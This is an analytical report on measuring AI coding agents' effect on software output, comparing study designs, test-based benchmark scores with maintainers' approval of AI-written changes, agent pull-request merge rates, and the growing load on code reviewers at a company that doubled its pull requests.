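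Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of command-line agents by comparing adopters' output with a forecast of what it would have been without the agents, based on engineers who never used them. Adopters merged 24% more PRs than forecast, with an interval from 15% to 34%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero, so adopters weren't already outpacing the forecast. That check wouldn't detect the effect of a busy project that happened to start in January. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, employs the researchers who wrote both studies.

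In the same study, engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more PRs in the weeks they used it than in the weeks they didn't, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11% more. In the GitHub study behind the 180% figure, however, Claude Code users had by far the largest gains. The tools and measures weren't identical, but a reversal this large suggests that differences between users and their work explain some of the apparent difference between tools.

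### Ranking the evidence and combining it

The table lists the designs from most to least reliable as evidence that AI caused a gain. The order assumes that each study is reasonably large and well run.

| Design | Examples | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random offer of a tool at work | Cui and colleagues | Little bias, but often a lot of noise |
| Random assignment of tasks | Becker and colleagues, METR | Too low if people withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
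| Adopters compared with non-adopters over time | Murphy-Hill and colleagues, Chen and Stratton | Too high if people adopt when busy; too low if the comparison group uses AI unnoticed |
| One person's heavy and light weeks | Heilman and colleagues, Daniotti and colleagues | Too high if AI-heavy weeks contain easier work; too low if researchers mislabel AI use or adjust away saved time |
| Before-and-after totals | Navigara | Usually too high |
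| Self-reports | METR | Usually too high, occasionally too low |

Studies in the third group are more convincing when a company, rather than an individual programmer, decides when to adopt AI, as in Chen and Stratton's study, because one programmer's busy month then can't explain the gain. The firm's own growth still could, if it bought AI tools just as it was expanding.

A good way to combine these estimates is to start from the randomized one closest to the case at hand, correct it for its known bias, and use the observational estimates to judge how large the correction should be. The estimates should be for similar tools and the same stage of production. Averaging them all would be a mistake because biases don't cancel out the way random noise does. Self-reports can suggest where to look for a gain but shouldn't affect the estimate of its size.

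For experienced developers using the tools of early 2026, a reasonable estimate is that AI multiplies merged PRs by 1.06 to 1.25, with the upper half of that range more likely. The low end comes from METR's late-2025 trial, which found a 6% time saving over the whole sample. Treating that as a multiplier of 1.06 assumes that developers spent the time they saved on more tasks of the same kind. The estimate should be higher than 1.06 because developers withheld the tasks that AI would have helped with most. The high end comes from the two Microsoft studies, which point to a multiplier of about 1.25. The gain could be larger still, since Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors and the 24% leaves out whatever they had gained from it. Today's models are also stronger, and METR's pilot suggests that the gain on some kinds of work has grown a great deal since then.

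Some reported gains, such as the 109% rise in commits with sync agents, have no randomized estimate. The evidence on autocomplete doesn't support correcting such figures by a fixed amount, such as cutting them in half. The matched comparison in the GitHub study gave 36% more commits and 11% more PRs opened. The random offers gave 14% more commits and 26% more PRs completed, each with a standard error of about 10 points. Matching therefore gave the higher figure for commits and the lower one for PRs. Without specific evidence of bias, such as output that was already rising before the tool arrived, a forecaster should keep the observational figure and widen the range around it in both directions.

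## Testing whether the work would be accepted

Even when AI clearly raises output, the added work may include some that a project would reject. Reviewing a large sample of AI-written code takes a long time, so forecasters often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. On most coding benchmarks, a model's score is the share of tasks on which its code passes a set of tests. Anyone who reads a score of 60% as "this model can fix 60% of our bugs" assumes that a reviewer would approve all the code that passes.

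That assumption could easily fail for the login repair in the notes app. Suppose an agent makes the app skip all clean-up of any email address that contains a plus sign. The new test logs in with a lower-case address and passes. A reviewer who knows that customers type capital letters would reject the change, because those customers still can't log in. Tests can also fail a good repair, for example by calling a function by a name that nobody gave the agent.

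### How maintainers judged code that had passed

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed AI-written changes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

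Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 PRs written by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers reviewed on GitHub as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the projects' automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI changes.

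The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had accepted all of them. On average, they rated these changes about 90% of the way to mergeable, so a lot of their objections were about finishing touches that reviewers disagree on.

METR used the 68% to correct the AI results. Since maintainers approve only 68% of work known to be acceptable, a model as good as the original programmers would score about 68%, not 100%. If maintainers approve a model's changes on 34% of the problems, its corrected rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. This rate is relative to human work, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would approve half of the model's changes.

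After this correction, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The average rates follow from these two gaps. If P is the share of problems passed and A the share approved, then P − A = 34.9 and P − A ÷ 0.68 = 24.2. Solving these gives a pass rate of about 58% and an approval rate of about 23%, or 33% after correction. The maintainers therefore approved about 39% of the changes that passed the tests, or 58% after correction. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these changes.

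The correction is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human-written changes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected approval rate anywhere from 28% to 41%. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers' only mistake is rejecting good work. If they also approved one in ten of the changes they should have rejected, the true share of acceptable changes among those that passed the tests would be about 51% instead of 58%.

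The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so the study can't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

### Why they said no

For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason. Some changes didn't solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. Others solved it but broke other code. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions.

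The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also more often found that its changes didn't fix the problem. Maintainers approved Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were only about quality, whereas 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Test scores would have shown some of these differences as progress and missed others.

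Evidence is weak that the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates is widening. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. Forecasters therefore have good reason to adjust test scores downward, but little reason to make the adjustment larger each year.

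A modest gap in scores can become a large one when forecasters convert scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very long or very short tasks, but METR considers the large difference between them its most reliable finding about time horizons.

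METR notes that the agents in its study had one attempt at each problem and no feedback, while a human contributor can normally revise a change after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the results don't show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The problems were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, several generations behind the models developers use now.

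### Tests that fail correct code

METR's figures count every change that failed the tests as unacceptable, so they will be too low if the tests reject correct changes. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

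METR had looked for such errors and found few. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. But the sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. OpenAI's engineers examined only problems on which a model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

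Benchmarks can also overstate ability, because models may have seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems.

OpenAI at first recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had lax tests that let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, lax tests were the problem the reviewing engineers named most often. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements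 or memory. Correcting such a score therefore takes more than adding back the tasks the model failed because of unfair tests.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and divided them into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability.

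The grading works in several ways:

- Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem. A language model can first adapt them to the names the agent chose, so a correct solution shouldn't fail over a function name.
- The project's own build and formatting checks have to pass.
- The agent's tests run on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there wouldn't have caught the bug.
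- Limits on which files and how many lines an agent may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model judges design and style against the maintainer's written instructions.

One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so an ordinary test would have passed the change, but it failed on a blocker because the lines would be separated if someone later changed where warnings go.

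A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the available points. If a model passes every blocker on six tasks out of ten and earns 80% of the points on each, its pass rate is 60% and its score is 48%. The score therefore can't exceed the share of changes that meet the merge requirements, and it's usually lower.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) kept this method but added harder tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its attempts must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did. But maintainers don't read the individual changes. They wrote criteria in advance, and a language model applies some of them.

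The score also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the first version of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. When Cognition moved from version 1.1 to version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and the score of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

This makes it risky to compare FrontierCode with other benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. Much of that gap probably comes from task difficulty, not from reviewers rejecting code that passes the tests, because the FrontierCode score the article gives for Opus 4.8, 13.4%, is its result on the 50 hardest tasks. METR's study is a better basis for discounting test scores because it graded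 the same changes with both tests and reviewers.

### What happens to agents' pull requests in public projects

Public projects show how agents' work fares in real reviews, but acceptance rates vary widely. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 PRs by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks). The projects merged 71% of the PRs overall, with rates of 83% for Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex opened about two-thirds of the PRs, and the other four agents' combined rate was only 51%. Rates also varied by type of work, from 84% for documentation changes to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

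It is hard to tell from these numbers how much worse agents are without a comparable rate for human PRs. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code PRs from early 2025 with 567 PRs that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% of the others. Many PRs in both groups changed before they were merged. Projects merged 46% of all the Claude Code PRs as first submitted, and 53% of all the others. METR's study allowed no revision, so its results are more comparable to these lower figures.

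Claude Code's acceptance rate was 84% in Watanabe and colleagues' study and 59% in Ehsani and colleagues'. Part of the reason is that Watanabe and colleagues left out PRs that were still open and developers for whom they couldn't find enough matching human PRs. A developer with a long record in a project is likely to know what it will accept, and may well have checked the agent's work before submitting it. The agents also rank differently across studies, with Codex first in Ehsani and colleagues' data and Claude first in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026).

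Agents also tend to work in different projects from people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Within the same project, and after adjusting for size, date and type of tool, agents' PRs were less likely to be merged than human ones, by 4 points when the PR didn't disclose the agent and by 10 points when it did. Across all projects, however, 87.4% of PRs by undisclosed agents were merged, compared with 78.9% of human PRs, probably because people used undisclosed agents mostly in projects that merge nearly everything.

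Comparing within projects doesn't solve every problem, because people can often merge their own work. In the five projects in *Merged, Not Measured*, 41% of agent PRs and 80% of human PRs were merged, while 35% and 53% were approved by someone other than the author. PRs with this approval were merged at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Without it, 12% of agent PRs and 61% of human PRs were merged. If unapproved human PRs had also been merged 12% of the time, the overall human merge rate would have been about 57%. So more than half of the 39-point gap comes from the difference in merge rates among unapproved PRs, which may partly reflect who had permission to merge.

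Merge rate is also a poor measure of quality because PRs often go unmerged for reasons other than the quality of the code. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 unmerged agent PRs by hand. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks. Reviewers identified the code as wrong or incomplete in just 34. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar pattern in 92 rejected Claude Code PRs. Nobody gave a reason in 59 cases, and only four rejections were clearly about the quality of the code. METR's maintainers, by contrast, had to read every change and explain each rejection, and they found many faults.

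Good work may go unmerged because nobody read the PR. Merge rates can also stay high because projects review less carefully, and some faults come to light only after merging. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of reviewed agent PRs had reviews only from other AI tools. The figure for human PRs in the same projects was 53%.

The table shows agents' acceptance rates as a fraction of the human rate in each comparison.

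| Comparison | Agents | Humans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues, merged in the end | 84% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Watanabe and colleagues, merged as first submitted | 46% | 53% | 0.86 |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, agent undisclosed, same project | 75% | 79% | 0.95 |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, agent disclosed, same project | 69% | 79% | 0.87 |
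| *Merged, Not Measured*, approved by someone else | 35% | 53% | 0.66 |

### From a test score to an acceptance rate

A team that has only a benchmark score can estimate how often its reviewers would approve an agent's unrevised work in five steps.

1. Find the pass rate, meaning the share of tasks on which the code passed all the tests. A FrontierCode score isn't a pass rate, and it already includes a merge standard, so the remaining steps don't apply to it.
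2. Check whether anyone has audited the benchmark, and widen the range for faulty tests and memorized answers. For SWE-bench Verified, correct solutions might have failed on up to about 16% of the problems, while memorized fixes push the score the other way.
3. Multiply the pass rate by the corrected share of passing changes that maintainers approve. METR's results give 0.58, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the uncertainty in the human baseline alone.
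4. Multiply by the share of human-written changes that the team's own reviewers approve at first submission. This step is easy to forget, because the corrected rate looks like an ordinary percentage.
5. Compare the result with a sample of the team's own work. Reviewers can judge 50 agent changes mixed with 50 human ones, without knowing which are which. A sample of that size measures each rate to within about 14 points.

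If an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks, the third step gives 41% (0.70 × 0.58). For a team whose reviewers approve 80% of human changes at first submission, the estimate is then about 32%, with a range of roughly 28% to 39%. The estimate is probably too low for current models, which may write cleaner code than those METR tested, and for any team whose developers revise the agent's work. It may be too high if the team's tasks are much larger than the benchmark's 17-line fixes. The sample in the fifth step is the best check on the estimate, and its result should replace the estimate if the two disagree.

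METR's factor of 0.58 applies to all agent work that passes the tests. It doesn't apply to PRs that developers chose to submit, because the developers have probably already discarded or repaired much of the bad work. The 65% gain in PRs opened that Demirer and colleagues found for sync agents is a gain in PRs of this kind. The ratios in the table are a better guide for them. They suggest that projects accept agent-written PRs at 0.66 to 0.95 times the human rate, with the upper part of that range more likely where experienced contributors supervise the agent.

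## Measuring the load on reviewers

A project that accepts 90% of agents' PRs today will accept 90% of twice as many only if its reviewers can keep up. If they can't, the PRs may pile up, or reviewers may let them through with less scrutiny. A backlog limits the number of merged PRs, while lighter scrutiny lets it rise, so that number alone doesn't show how well reviewers are keeping up.

### Why waiting times rise so suddenly

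Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 PRs a day. In the simplest queue model, PRs arrive at random moments, some take much longer to review than others, and the team reviews them one at a time. The average time from opening a PR to the end of its review is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) days, with capacity and arrivals both measured in PRs per day.

| PRs arriving per day | Average time to finish review | Average number of unfinished PRs |
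|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| More than 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

PRs wait even when reviewers have time to spare, because they arrive in bunches and reviewers can't use quiet periods to review PRs that haven't arrived yet. The less spare time reviewers have, the longer each bunch takes to clear. Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5, a rise of 19%, quadruples the average time from a PR's arrival to the end of its review. Above 10 arrivals a day, the reviewers' capacity, the backlog grows without limit. With 12 arrivals a day it grows by two PRs a day, and after 60 working days it contains 120 PRs, or 12 days of reviewing.

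Small pilots can miss the load that AI puts on reviewers. Suppose a team opens 8 PRs a day and its reviewers can finish 10. If a tenth of the developers double their output, the team opens 8.8 PRs a day and the average time to get one reviewed rises from 0.5 days to 0.83, which few people would notice. If all the developers double their output, the team opens 16 PRs a day but the reviewers still finish only 10, so a 100% gain in PRs opened becomes a 25% gain in PRs reviewed.

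PR size matters too. If AI makes PRs longer, so that each review takes 25% more time, reviewers who could handle 10 a day can handle only 8. A team already receiving 8 a day would have no spare review capacity, even if it opened no more PRs than before.

Real reviewers' capacity varies because they can skim, approve without comment or leave the reading to software. At one company under pressure to raise output, much of the extra work got through review in these ways.

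### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of PRs merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; first posted in July, revised in December) followed 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026.

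The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. New hires don't explain the increase, because the output of the 246 developers active at both times rose to 2.15 times its earlier level. The company's own measure, which counts merged PRs and includes engineers who produced nothing that month, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

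How much of this came from AI is less clear. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then compared that change with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Suppose an AI user goes from 20 PRs a month to 44, while a coworker who doesn't use AI goes from 20 to 30. The user's output grew by a factor of 2.2 and the coworker's by 1.5, so the estimated effect of AI is 2.2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.47. The study's estimate was 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

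The comparison leaves out anything that raised all developers' output in the same month, which accounts for much of the company's increase in early 2026. Some or all of that shared increase may also have come from AI. Automated reviewers may have sped up everyone's PRs, and about a third of the supposed non-users had opened at least one PR that the company labeled as AI-written. But the target itself, or some other change at the company, could also have raised everyone's output. He and colleagues therefore estimate AI's effect at about 1.5 if AI caused none of the shared increase and 2.09 if it caused all of it.

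The true gain could be below the lower end, because that estimate relies on the link between accumulated AI use and output, and developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low, because by early 2026 hardly any non-adopters were left to compare with.

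The company was also unusually well suited to AI, because it had no cap on AI tool spending and much of its code was new. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code should therefore expect a smaller gain overall.

### Were the added pull requests real work?

Engineers who must double their number of changes can do so without more work, most easily by splitting each change in two. He et al. looked for this in four ways.

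They first checked the timing. Output rose by only about 10% soon after the announcement, and each developer's gain began when that person started using AI. If people had simply been responding to pressure, output should have jumped for everyone right away.

The PRs also got larger. The median went from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The added work was not mostly routine. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many PRs overall, but 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Maintenance work, such as updating dependencies, grew at about the overall rate.

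Finally, developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, but the extra days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make deliberate inflation unlikely, but none of them measures the value of the added code. A feature that no customer wants would have passed all four. Coding agents write long code, so a bigger PR may not do more. The researchers sorted PRs into features and fixes largely by title, which AI tools write in a more regular format than people do, and a third of the PRs didn't fit any category. They had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

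### What happened to review

The company's total PR volume grew faster than output per developer and reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. By then AI had written about 90% of the PRs. The number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Human review did not keep up with the number of PRs. The share of PRs that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all PRs, while automated reviews rose from about 19% of PRs to 84%.

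Applying these shares to the PRs per developer shows how much the gain depends on what counts as accepted. The figures are approximate because they assume that the earlier shares hold for the same months in which the 21.2 was measured.

| PRs per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.09 |
| Reviewed by a person | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.60 |
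| Commented on by a person | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.13 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.1 |

Counting only the PRs that a person commented on shows almost no gain, but that test is too strict because a reviewer may read a good PR closely and have nothing to add. The 2.09 figure overstates the gain if the unreviewed PRs are worse than the ones people used to check.

The waiting times fit the queue model at first. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to completion rose in 2025, peaking at about 66 hours. It then fell in early 2026 because more PRs skipped written human review. For PRs that did get a written human review, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

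The usual signs of quality hardly changed. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and AI-written PRs were merged as often as other PRs by the same author in the same month. The share of PRs that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, though their number per developer rose about 1.4 times. He and colleagues give little weight to the merge rate because a lenient reviewer merges more PRs. They read the revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which does not rule out slower damage to the code.

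### Goodhart's law

When more PRs are opened and reviewers keep their standards, waits get longer and the number of PRs merged rises less than the number opened. If reviewers relax their standards, the merged count keeps rising, but a merge becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. The count then rises more than the amount of work that would have met the old standards.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

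Under Goodhart's law, a measure can fail even when everyone behaves honestly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, only one of which is gaming. The one that fits the company best is extremal Goodhart, in which pressure on a measure pushes conditions outside the range where it tracked the goal. When people wrote the PRs and colleagues reviewed nearly all of them, a merge usually meant that two people thought the change was worth having. That depended on reviewers having time, and doubling the number of PRs used up that time. The four checks on the added PRs mostly test for gaming, so passing them doesn't show that a merge still means the same thing.

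A simpler mechanism, regressional Goodhart, affects anyone who uses merged counts to choose between tools. The count is an imperfect measure of the goal, as height is of basketball skill, so the top-ranked tool probably owes some of its lead to factors that raise the count without serving the goal.

### Signs of lighter review elsewhere

Review also seems to have become lighter in places without a target like the company's, though the target may have sped up the change. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. In addition, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thorough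 review they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

The survey also found some changes for the better. Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said AI had already removed the small faults. If so, fewer comments sometimes mean cleaner code.

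In public projects, reviewers grew more lenient toward agents as they gained experience with them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so a queue can grow even as reviewers become less strict.

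Better agents could explain some of this, since reviewers should approve more code when the code is better. Approval rates for human PRs in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but that is consistent with both better agents and habituation. Yu and colleagues favor habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also reduced their comments the most. They did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so the question remains open.

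Much of the drop in human review may come from a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined PRs merged in open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of PRs with no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted PRs was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%. A project-wide average can therefore hide much unreviewed work by the project's most productive members.

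### How well software reviews code

A fall in human review would matter little if automated reviewers were as good as people. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using bugs that people had already found and fixed. They gave an AI reviewer the PR that introduced each bug, without saying that a bug existed, and checked whether the bug appeared among its five most important findings. On 1,000 tasks from 98 public projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

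The study also gives a figure of 50% for human reviewers, which is easy to misread. Half of the bugs in the test were ones that reviewers had caught before merging, and the other half were ones they had missed, so the human score would be 50% however good the reviewers were. Two other numbers are more useful:

- Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that had slipped past human reviewers.
- It missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

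Human and AI review together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in the test (50% plus 64.2% of the other 50%). This is good news for a company that adds AI review to human review. A company that replaces human review would miss the second group, which is 32.1% of all the bugs. It would also miss problems other than bugs, since people were much better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

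The results are probably too favorable for a typical company. On 800 tasks from two very large private code bases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider code. Agents also did worse on larger PRs, and AI tends to make PRs larger. The test doesn't count false alarms or bugs that nobody has found yet. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells an AI reviewer.

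A different test, *PROBE* (2026), suggests that agents and people notice different kinds of bugs. Agents searched whole code bases instead of single PRs and found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of language models judged most of the agents' reported bugs to be real, but these tended to be local errors such as wrong arithmetic. The maintainers' fixes more often dealt with input that the program didn't handle fully or errors in the parts that other programs use.

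False alarms and minor suggestions also take time, because someone has to read them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects up to November 2025. Projects adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted changes. Developers therefore had to deal with more than six times as many unused suggestions from AI as from people. Some of the unused AI suggestions may have been good, since developers can ignore a bot more easily than a colleague.

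PRs that only software has reviewed are also merged less often. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agent PRs that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68% of those with comments only from people. This doesn't show that automated review causes rejection, because a PR that interests no one gets no human comments and is also unlikely to be merged.

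These last two studies and the one on habituation use data from 2025, and reviewing models have improved quickly since. The studies on habituation and on automated comments also use the same collection of agent PRs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that researchers using this collection have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

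Even a good automated reviewer may not shorten the queue, because it can attract more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used GitHub's introduction of Copilot's reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. In projects that adopted it, PR submissions and the maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer PRs, but bots, mostly simple programs that open routine PRs, kept submitting more. Human PRs got through faster and bot PRs took longer.

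In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI to review code were slightly more likely to struggle to keep up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers are probably the most likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI made things worse. But it does make it risky to assume that buying an AI reviewer will remove the limit on output.

### Signs that the gate is holding or loosening

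Four figures show how a team's reviewers are coping. All four should exclude bots, and the comparison should start before the team adopted AI tools.

| Sign | What to measure | The company that set the target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of PRs reviewed by a person other than the author | 89% → 68% |
| Depth | Share of PRs with a written human comment | 39% → 21% |
| Waiting time | Time to complete the slowest tenth of PRs that get a written human review | 63 hours → 73 hours, after a peak of 114 |
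| Reviewer numbers | Growth in reviewers compared with growth in PRs | 1.5 times, against 3.1 times |

If coverage and depth stay steady while waiting times lengthen, reviewers are keeping to their standards and the gain in merged PRs is sound. However, writing code even faster will add little until the team finds more review time. If coverage or depth falls, the merged count probably overstates the gain, even if waiting times look fine. The earliest warning comes from comparing the number of PRs with the number of reviewers, because if PRs increase much faster, waits must eventually get longer or reviews lighter.

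Suppose a team merged 100 PRs a month before adopting AI, 90 of them after human review, and now merges 180, 108 of them after human review. Merged PRs have grown by a factor of 1.8 and reviewed PRs by a factor of 1.2, so the gain in work that meets the old standard is probably between the two. A sample of merged PRs can show how much to subtract from the merged count.

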